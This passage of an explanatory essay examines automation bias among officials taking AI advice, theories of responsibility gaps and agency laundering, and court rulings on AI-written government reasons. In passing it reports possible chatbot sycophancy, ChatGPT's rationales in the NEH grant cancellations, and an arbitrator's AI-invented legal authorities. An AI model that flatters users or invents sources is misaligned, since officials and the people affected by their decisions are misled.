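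The differences are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. People averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing, so many would have been sensible to accept help from a reliable adviser. A separate, more informative analysis looked at people who had done badly in practice and changed an answer on AI advice. The share of changes that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with more. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people judge which advice to take, as well as how much.

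Kahn and Horowitz later repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin and 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the picture against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

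The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did, but they also worried more about its dangers and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as good calibration, and it would be sensible in real service. In the experiment, though, the label had no bearing on accuracy, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. If an army called a system "tested" without testing it properly, it might mislead its most careful officers.

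Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to interpret. The totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are almost exactly what one would expect if Kahn and colleagues had counted every easier round with AI advice, so they probably include many people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

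The comparison of the two groups has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted finished the survey. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the public's 52%, although the gap in accepting wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. The experiment could not detect omission errors, and judging a still picture in a survey is much slower work than Central Command reportedly did with Maven during the war with Iran.

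### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team used as a comparison. Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's. By their measure, people who accept bad advice equally often from both show no automation bias, even if they accept it every time. This is a fair test of whether people defer more to machines than to human experts, but it doesn't show whether an official would catch a machine's mistake, which is what someone wrongly accused of fraud would care about.

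The tasks also differed. Skitka's students had to operate a joystick and had no opinion about a gauge until they looked at it. The Dutch police could compare the advice with their own professional judgement, and the people in the aircraft surveys had to give their own answer before seeing a recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also says that the type of task and the level of automation affect whether people rely on a machine too much or too little.

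The experiments suggest that people defer most when they are busy and have no view of their own, and least when the machine contradicts something they already believe. A caseworker with sixty files and no opinion about any of them is in much the same position as Skitka's students, while a minister who has promised a closure is closer to the police officers. Expertise doesn't always protect people from bad advice. Wrong AI suggestions have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, perhaps because even experts can be unsure about a borderline image.

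All these experiments used short advice that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Kahn and colleagues' cadets learned only whether the "AI algorithm" classified a plane as friendly or hostile. An official using a chatbot gets several paragraphs of fluent text and can argue back. If the chatbot is sycophantic, she may rarely see the disagreement that made the police officers stop and rely on their own judgement. She could then both trust the machine too much and follow only welcome advice. The cadets' and police officers' results may therefore not carry over to judges, analysts or civil servants who use language models.

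### Which remedies have worked?

Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested three kinds of training. Students given the usual training were told they could check the aid against the other instruments, and they followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Students told they must check followed 3.31, too small a drop to count as a reliable improvement. Students in the third group were also told they must check, and they learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group.

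That is a substantial effect for a short lesson, but the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The lesson didn't reduce omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction on the screen than to keep looking for a warning that never appeared. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no measurable effect on either kind of error, which suggests that the small print under a chatbot's answer may not help much either.

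General education about AI might help, but the evidence is indirect. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but they differ from other young people in many other ways, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve even raises the possibility that a short course could increase reliance on AI, by moving people from knowing little and being wary to the middling level of knowledge where reliance was highest. But they compared different people at one point in time and did not measure how teaching people about AI changed their reliance on it.

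Explanations have a mixed record. Selten and colleagues gave some of the police officers in their study simple, everyday reasons for each recommendation and found no effect on trust. They also cite earlier research in which explanations helped users spot an algorithm's mistakes, and a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect recommendations. An explanation probably helps most when it gives the reader something to check. For example, an officer who is told "Block the north road because the car was last seen there" can call the patrol that saw it. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, supports this. The designs that worked best encouraged people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations could make misplaced trust more likely.

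Studies conflict on whether accountability reduces automation bias. In Mosier's experiment, making airline pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites other work in which social accountability did reduce the bias, and suggests that this matters for visible or elected officials such as judges. The pilots in Mosier's experiment who already felt accountable did check more. This may mean that it matters whether people believe someone will really question them, or these pilots may just have been more conscientious.

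Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. This is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that users have to think before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. Everyone in the aircraft surveys answered before seeing the advice, so the surveys can't show how large the effect might be for military tasks, or how much of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice came from having already committed to an answer.

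Deciding first could help the caseworker with sixty files, who would at least have to look at each one before seeing its score. It would help the minister much less, because she had made up her mind about the inspectorate before she opened the chatbot. Writing her view down might even make her more attached to it and quicker to dismiss an answer in favor of keeping the inspectorate open.

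## Who is responsible when a decision follows an AI recommendation?

If an official cites an AI output that turns out to be wrong, few people would blame a caseworker who had no time to question it as much as they would blame a minister who went looking for an answer that suited her. Some philosophers argue that, as machines do more of the work behind decisions, there will be harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

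### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its first premise is that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives.

The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The manual may be unwritten, as with a candle. Matthias says that if someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

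The second premise is that learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic by trial and error and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Inspecting the lift would not have helped much either, since a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that people can't interpret directly. Neither the maker nor the user had enough control, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias also thinks society can't realistically give such machines up, and concludes that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

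Sparrow applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He adds the moral premise that a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths in it. The dead soldiers' relatives, for instance, are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they can't control a machine that learns to make its own choices. The commander sent the weapon but did not pick the target. The machine picked it, but punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would satisfy a grieving family. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are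 independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

### When a person approves each recommendation

Both arguments are mainly about machines that act by themselves, not about recommendations that a person must approve.

In a footnote, Matthias considers requiring a human expert to verify each of a machine's diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He replies that people build such machines for places with no expert, and that nobody would need a machine that had to come with one. That may be true of a remote clinic, but governments often buy software to help the experts they already have get through more files. His stronger argument is that supervision becomes impossible when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or works too fast for her to follow. An analyst who spends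 20 seconds on each name is close to being unable to supervise the machine.

Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for some time, though he expected armies to drop the requirement eventually, because people are slow and an enemy can disrupt communications with them. He also saw that part of the problem would remain even with human approval. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible for destroying the wrong target if the display is wrong.

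Under Matthias's conditions, the pilot could have chosen not to fire but did not know a crucial fact. That ignorance is an excuse only if the pilot couldn't reasonably have known better. A pilot with ten seconds and no other source of information has this excuse, but one who ignored a radio call identifying the aircraft does not. Even if the pilot is blameless, the people who chose the display may be at fault, especially if they knew how often it was wrong.

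Matthias would object that knowing how often a machine fails is not the same as controlling it. He argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, is not enough because it doesn't rule out an error in a particular case. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, because people are often responsible for risks they can describe only in general terms. For example, a driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger to children even though she doesn't know which child she might hit.

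Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that nobody can fully predict what it will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He sees a responsibility gap only if the machine makes choices of its own in some richer sense. A risk score or a list of targets doesn't do that, since it has no effect until somebody acts on it. Many of these tools also don't learn while in use. A fraud model with fixed weights gives the same score for the same file every time, however hard the score is to explain.

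### Looking beyond the last decision

The gap also shrinks when we look beyond the final output. Another of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Matthias asks who controlled the collision, while Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, ask what the manufacturer did beforehand. If the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, it controlled that decision, even though it did not control the gallop. In the same way, a ministry can be at fault for buying software without asking about its errors, and a commander for giving analysts 20 seconds, even if neither understands neural networks.

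Designers, buyers and users can all be responsible for the same harm, and blaming one doesn't automatically reduce the blame the others deserve. Sparrow argues that a manufacturer that makes a weapon's limits clear passes the responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. That gives suppliers a fair defence, but only if the buyer could understand the warning and the supplier told the whole truth. A general denial of responsibility doesn't show that either condition was met.

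Some philosophers have proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. Someone would then have to answer questions about the machine's actions, but accepting responsibility can't make her guilty of something she could neither foresee nor prevent. A minister may owe parliament an explanation, and perhaps her resignation, for a failure that was not her fault. Someone can therefore be held accountable even when no one is to blame, whatever the law says about the state's own liability.

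Some apparent responsibility gaps come from the way an institution organises its work. In Robodebt, for example, if staff really were not allowed to check the system's results, managers had made that rule and could have changed it. The problem was not a learning machine that had escaped human control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn against dismissing responsibility gaps as a false problem, but also against expecting a new technical or legal tool to solve them by itself. They recommend designing people's roles, the rules and the technology together, so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people are able to do. If analysts are to be responsible for checking results, for example, their shifts need to leave time for it.

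### The moral crumple zone

Even when someone is responsible, the blame can fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with only limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong way to recover from a stall. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that they mainly monitored,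 and that the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose rose too steeply for the computer to accept the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

The safety driver in a self-driving car is a closer parallel to the official who approves recommendations. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also switched off the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver may well have been looking down,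 but her job required something people are bad at, which is staying alert while a machine does nearly everything.

Elish allows that operators sometimes make mistakes and that they aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators couldn't see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. A handful of accidents can't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to distrust the first explanation.

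Craig Guildford's first account of the invented football match also blamed someone lower down, by attributing the mistake to one person's Google search. But the person who used Copilot was not necessarily a crumple zone. Checking a fixture list is easy, so whoever had the time to do it and didn't bears some of the blame. If the force had told staff to use Copilot and given them no time to check its answers, their managers would bear more.

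### Agency laundering

In a crumple zone, a person takes the blame and the machine is protected. An official can also do the reverse and protect herself by pointing to a machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this reverse case *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering, where criminals mix illegal cash with honest income to hide where the cash came from.

In the simplest example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought caused fire. She could do it herself, but she wants to avoid the anger of the phlogiston scholars, so she gives the decision to a committee of people she knows will vote for abolition. When the scholars complain, she says that the committee decided.

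This chair meets all five of Rubel and colleagues' conditions. She is responsible for the curriculum, gives something else a part in the result, and implies that it is neutral or reliable. This obscures her own part, so she fails to give a proper account of what she did. Another chair might expect the same vote but appoint a full committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. She launders nothing, because she has only the delegation to explain. Abolishing the subject may be sensible in both cases, but the first chair wrongs her colleagues because they can't ask for her real reasons.

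The Houston school district scored teachers with a commercial program that used their students' test results, and in the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not audit their scores. The district said that correcting one score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's. It defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs. They report that a court agreed the district had violated the teachers' right to due process.

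Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge referred to a commercial risk score that rated Loomis "high risk", but also cited Loomis's conduct and history. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons, and barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps responsibility with the judge. They admit that he might, without realising it, have found his own reasons for a conclusion that came from the score. Requiring independent reasons can't easily reveal this.

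The minister who told parliament that "AI analysis" had found the Rivers Inspectorate redundant may not count as a launderer. Laundering requires that whatever is blamed for the result actually brought it about, as the chair's committee did. If the minister had settled on the closure a month earlier, the chatbot contributed nothing to the decision, and she misled parliament about her reasons. Her case would fit the concept better if she had asked officials to build a scoring system, chosen weights that would put the inspectorate at the bottom, and then deferred to the ranking.

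Appealing to the responsibility gap can also be a form of laundering. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a toy manufacturer that responds to an injury by saying machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen it. The injury may have been unforeseeable, but this response draws attention away from the manufacturer's decision to sell the toy untested.

### Does the public accept the excuse?

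Officials can use an AI recommendation to deflect blame only if people accept it as an excuse. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether Americans blame a judge less for a mistake that an algorithm recommended. Their first experiment pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, he had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and he either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to send the man to prison. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

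Following the algorithm raised the judge's blame by 9% of the scale, or about 0.8 points, although Ozer and colleagues had predicted, before analysing any data, that it would reduce it. Readers also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. Overruling the algorithm raised the judge's blame by about 6% of the scale, or half a point, which was not significantly different from the increase for following it. Whether the advice came from software or a person also made no significant difference.

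These effects are small. In a second experiment with new participants, people did not blame a judge who had an algorithm's advice significantly more or less than one who decided alone. It is therefore safer to conclude that the advice failed to protect the judge from blame than that it increased the blame. Some people in the second experiment seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected his duty to use his own judgement, which may explain why the advice didn't protect him. People who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm, while people who distrusted experts tended to blame him less.

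*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary of research published by MIT, reports that participants who read about apparently racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed. They did so even though they expected such systems to be less accurate in these areas. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

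The two studies may have reached different results because they involved different kinds of wrong. When a released driver kills someone, readers already know that the judge chose to release him, but when a decision looks racist, they have to guess at the motive, and outside advice makes an innocent one more plausible. In both studies, advice from a machine affected blame about as much as advice from a person, which suggests that citing an algorithm deflects blame no better than citing a human adviser.

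Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that whether an AI system explained its decisions did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People blamed the developers and users more when they thought an outcome was unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how they judged the AI.

None of these studies looked at ministers or commanders, who would have a party or an army to defend them, and nobody loses a job because survey respondents blame them. Officials may also act on the blame they expect, which could be quite different from the blame they would get. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expected part of the blame for a wrong decision to fall on the recommendation.

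Overruling a machine can still be riskier for an official, even if the public is even-handed. If a judge releases someone the software rated dangerous and he kills a pedestrian, there is a victim, a family and a score in the file. If the judge instead jails a harmless man because of a high score, nobody finds out that he was harmless. The judge in Ozer's experiment was always too lenient, so it can't show how people would react to a judge who jailed someone harmless. Officers who decide on strikes face a similar imbalance, though which mistake is riskier for them depends on whose deaths get investigated.

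### A dam that nobody inspected

Suppose the minister does close the Rivers Inspectorate. The environment agency now has too few inspectors, so it buys software that scores every private dam's risk of failure. An analyst reviews the low scores, and an approving officer signs the list of dams that will go without an inspection this year. Alder Dam is on the list. In November it bursts, and two people drown.

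An inquiry finds that the supplier built the software mostly from records of concrete dams, but Alder was an earth dam. In the supplier's own tests, the software missed four in ten dangerous earth dams. The agency's file on Alder contained a farmer's letter about a wet patch on the dam wall. The analyst had 200 dams to review in a 37.5-hour week, about eleven minutes each.

In the table, knowing something includes being able to find it out with reasonable effort.

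| Person | To deserve blame, would have to have known | And would have to have been able to |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | That the software was poor at spotting dangerous earth dams, and that the agency would use it on them | Warn the agency clearly, fix the software or refuse the sale |
| Analyst | That the file contained the letter, or might contain something like it | Read the file in the time allowed, and send Alder for inspection despite its score |
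| Approving officer | That the software was weak on earth dams, or that the analyst had only eleven minutes | Refuse to sign, or order inspections of some low-scoring dams |
| Minister | That the agency was relying on software which nobody independent had tested | Pay for more inspectors, or delay the software |

If the supplier hid its test results, it deserves much of the blame, though the agency could still have asked how the software performed on earth dams. If the results were on the first page of the contract, the agency knowingly took the risk. If the analyst was not allowed to overrule a score, blaming her would make her a crumple zone. If she was allowed to, but read the letter and did nothing because the score was low, she is at fault.

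The approving officer couldn't have spotted Alder Dam among thousands of names, but he knew he was signing for checks he hadn't seen, and he could have said so. The minister can be responsible without having heard of the dam or understanding the software. If officials hid the software's weaknesses from her, she has a good excuse, although she must still answer to parliament. She laundered her agency if she had the threshold set so that the inspections would fit her budget and then announced that the software had found the other dams safe.

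Suppose the software had rated Alder dangerous and the officer had crossed it off the inspection list. The dam's collapse proves that he was wrong, but not that he deserves blame. He acted reasonably if he had a recent engineer's report that found the wall sound, but not if he simply disliked the software. He should be judged as he would be for following a bad score, by whether his reasons were good enough given what he knew and what was at stake.

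In another version of the case, the supplier tests the software on thousands of earth dams and finds that it misses one dangerous dam in 100, while human inspectors miss three. The minister tells parliament this, the analyst reads the file carefully, and there is no letter, but Alder still bursts. Nobody deserves blame, just as nobody would if a careful inspector had missed a hidden crack. Matthias himself accepts that society bears the losses from accidents that are no one's fault.

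Blame is harder to assign if everyone was slightly careless. Suppose the supplier's warning was vague, the analyst skimmed the file, the officer trusted the analyst and the minister didn't ask. None of these lapses seems bad enough to make one person answerable for two deaths. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and it would arise with paper forms too. The strongest candidate for blame is then whoever could see how the whole process worked and had the power to change it. That is probably the head of the agency, or the minister if the agency head had warned her.

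## Can a government disown what its chatbot wrote?

To decide whether to overturn a government decision, a court asks who legally made it and whether they had lawful grounds. The court doesn't have to settle who is to blame. In May 2026 an American judge had to answer those two questions about a decision. ChatGPT had written many of the reasons for it, and the government's lawyers had tried to treat those reasons as ChatGPT's own.

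### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and exhibitions. In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant-holders sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

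Expert panels, staff and a council of private citizens normally review NEH grant applications before the agency's chair decides. A senior official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of grant cancellations.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) responded by rating every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant-making or the humanities. Cavanaugh sent the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322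 million still unspent. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and the government later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

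| Project | ChatGPT's answer | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit with a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | Yes | Would "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome | Yes | "Contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
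| Film about the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | Yes | Explores an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | Aims to "uplift and recognize" their contributions |
| Discussions of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | "Focuses on veterans" |

The prompt probably explains much of this. If someone asks whether a project relates "at all" to a vague idea, even a careful person might say yes surprisingly often. ChatGPT also wrote "Yes." before the explanation, which then had to fit that answer. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied rationales to satisfy what Fox seemed to want. Sycophancy could have played a part, but the question did not reveal which answer he hoped for, and the words "at all" may be enough to explain the responses.

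Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets as "DEI Rationales", alongside the staff ratings. McDonald received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. On 1 April he wrote that if a rationale itself showed no DEI component, DOGE should let the project continue, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's "either way". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's signature, which DOGE staff had typed for him.

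It is hard to say how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. DOGE marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so even a grant that got a "No" had a poor chance of surviving. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, wrote that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. But McMahon found that 1,057 were cancelled solely because of a supposed link to DEI, and the final lists also used the staff ratings. For some grants, the rationale may only have served to justify a decision that Fox and Cavanaugh would have made anyway. A "Yes" still mattered because, according to Cavanaugh's testimony, no grant related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep.

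### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, so there was no real constitutional problem. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon compared this defence to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that when the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

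The argument would be stronger if a model had introduced a racial criterion that nobody asked for or noticed, because much discrimination law depends on what officials intended. But here the criterion was written out in the spreadsheet, and Fox defended it under oath. When a lawyer asked him why the film about the Colfax Massacre counted as DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race".

A fraud score that disadvantages an ethnic group through a hidden correlation would be a harder case. No file would mention race, and people harmed by a policy that looks neutral generally have to show that officials had a discriminatory purpose. Ascher thinks evidence as blunt as ChatGPT's rationales is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

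McMahon gave three grounds for her ruling, and they depend on ChatGPT to very different degrees. The first is that Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, so DOGE had no authority to end them. This would be true however Fox had reviewed the applications.

The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising grant-holders for views that DOGE linked to DEI and for a supposed association with the Biden administration. The quality of ChatGPT's answers made no difference to this violation, because DOGE was still searching for disfavoured ideas, even if the search was clumsy.

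Finally, the government violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. ChatGPT mattered most on this point because its rationales cited such characteristics as criteria hundreds of times. Fox's list of search terms would have been strong evidence even without those rationales.

None of this bars an agency from using a chatbot or sets a standard for its accuracy. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* draws a broader lesson for companies, that nobody can choose a tool for a task and then blame the tool for the result. That is sound advice, but the constitutional rights in this case bind governments, so a claim against a private company would usually have to rely on other laws.

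Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from using the money elsewhere. But The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the order doesn't require the government to pay out the grants immediately.

The government normally has 60 days to appeal against such a ruling. Ascher's article, published on 2 July, a few days before that period would have ended, doesn't mention an appeal. A higher court could overturn the ruling without considering ChatGPT if it accepted the government's argument that this was a contract dispute and belonged in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders on cancelled grants that at least partly supported this view.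 McMahon held that those orders didn't control her case because it rested on the Constitution and on limits to official power, but a higher court may disagree.

### Reasons that are "arbitrary and capricious"

Most American disputes over AI-written reasons will probably arise under a more ordinary rule that the NEH ruling did not apply. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it concluded that manufacturers would mostly fit automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone.

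Under the *State Farm* test, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its choice satisfactorily, without ignoring an important aspect of the problem. The court judges the reasons the agency gave at the time and won't accept better ones that lawyers think of later.

The NEH plaintiffs also made this claim, but some of them conceded that the Supreme Court's emergency orders appeared to bar McMahon's court from hearing it, and she did not rule on it. Her decision is therefore no precedent on the rule courts most often use to review an agency's reasons.

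The cancellations would probably have failed the test. The letters told each grant-holder that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but nobody had checked whether the grant-holders had complied. The letters did not mention DEI. If the government had relied on ChatGPT's rationales instead, it would have had to explain why discussions about Chinese American veterans counted as DEI but discussions for Texan veterans did not.

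A chatbot's involvement shouldn't by itself make reasons arbitrary. Junior staff have long drafted reasons for their superiors to sign. If an official studies the evidence, makes up her mind and checks that the chatbot's draft states her actual reasons, a court has little cause to treat the draft differently from one written by junior staff.

A chatbot's draft causes a problem when it is more thorough than the official using it. Suppose an official repeals a rule on truck brakes, and the chatbot adds a paragraph on why older trucks don't need the rule, though nobody at the agency has thought about older trucks. The agency then appears to have considered an important aspect of the problem, and a judge who reads only that paragraph can't tell that it hasn't.

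American judges presume that officials did their work properly and rarely question them about their thinking. But judges are supposed to review the whole record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. In the NEH case, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, which showed how Fox had used the chatbot. By her reasoning, a prompt that helped produce the decision belongs in the record just as a memo does.

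The same rule applies when an agency writes regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Gemini, Google's language model, and that its general counsel had told staff he wanted "good enough" rules. A court will uphold a reasonable rule even if a better one exists, so his remark is less legally damaging than it sounds. The department must also publish most proposed rules, invite comments and respond to significant comments, so an outsider might spot an invented study before a rule takes effect.

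The department would still have to understand its own draft well enough to defend it. Gemini might save weeks of writing, but staff could need much of that time to check the draft, and an agency in a hurry might skip the checking. Ascher argues that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. He thinks the models might be good at reviewing research, setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in a draft rule. Finding weaknesses looks especially promising, because an official can check one objection much more easily than a whole rule. Letting Gemini both write the rule and answer the public's comments would be riskier, because the department could then complete the procedure without any official having weighed an objection.

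### The arbitrator's invented authorities

Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* describes a 2026 ruling in which a Quebec court quashed a private arbitrator's decision in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and a public health body. None of the court decisions and scholarly articles the arbitrator relied on existed, and they were central to his legal analysis. The court concluded that AI had generated significant parts of the decision.

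Courts usually can't overturn an arbitrator's decision just because he got the law wrong. The problem here was that the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his own decision. He could get help with drafting, as judges do from clerks and colleagues, as long as he made the decision himself. If the errors had been peripheral, the decision might have survived.

The two rulings are compatible because the courts were deciding different questions. McMahon was deciding whether the government was answerable for what it had adopted, and she treated ChatGPT's text as the government's own. The Quebec court was deciding whether an arbitrator had done a job that only he could do, and it held that an AI-generated decision was not really his. An official could lose on both points, because she can't blame the chatbot for an unlawful reason or defend the decision by pointing to her signature.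 McMahon made a similar point about McDonald, whose name on the letters she called "a fig leaf", though in his case two people from DOGE had taken over the decision.

Judges and arbitrators don't normally have to reveal how they reached a decision. According to Administrative Law Matters, the ruling shows that a court may lift that secrecy if a decision contains invented sources or other signs of AI use. The court may then require the decision-maker to explain how they used AI, including what prompts they entered, to find out whether they really made the decision.

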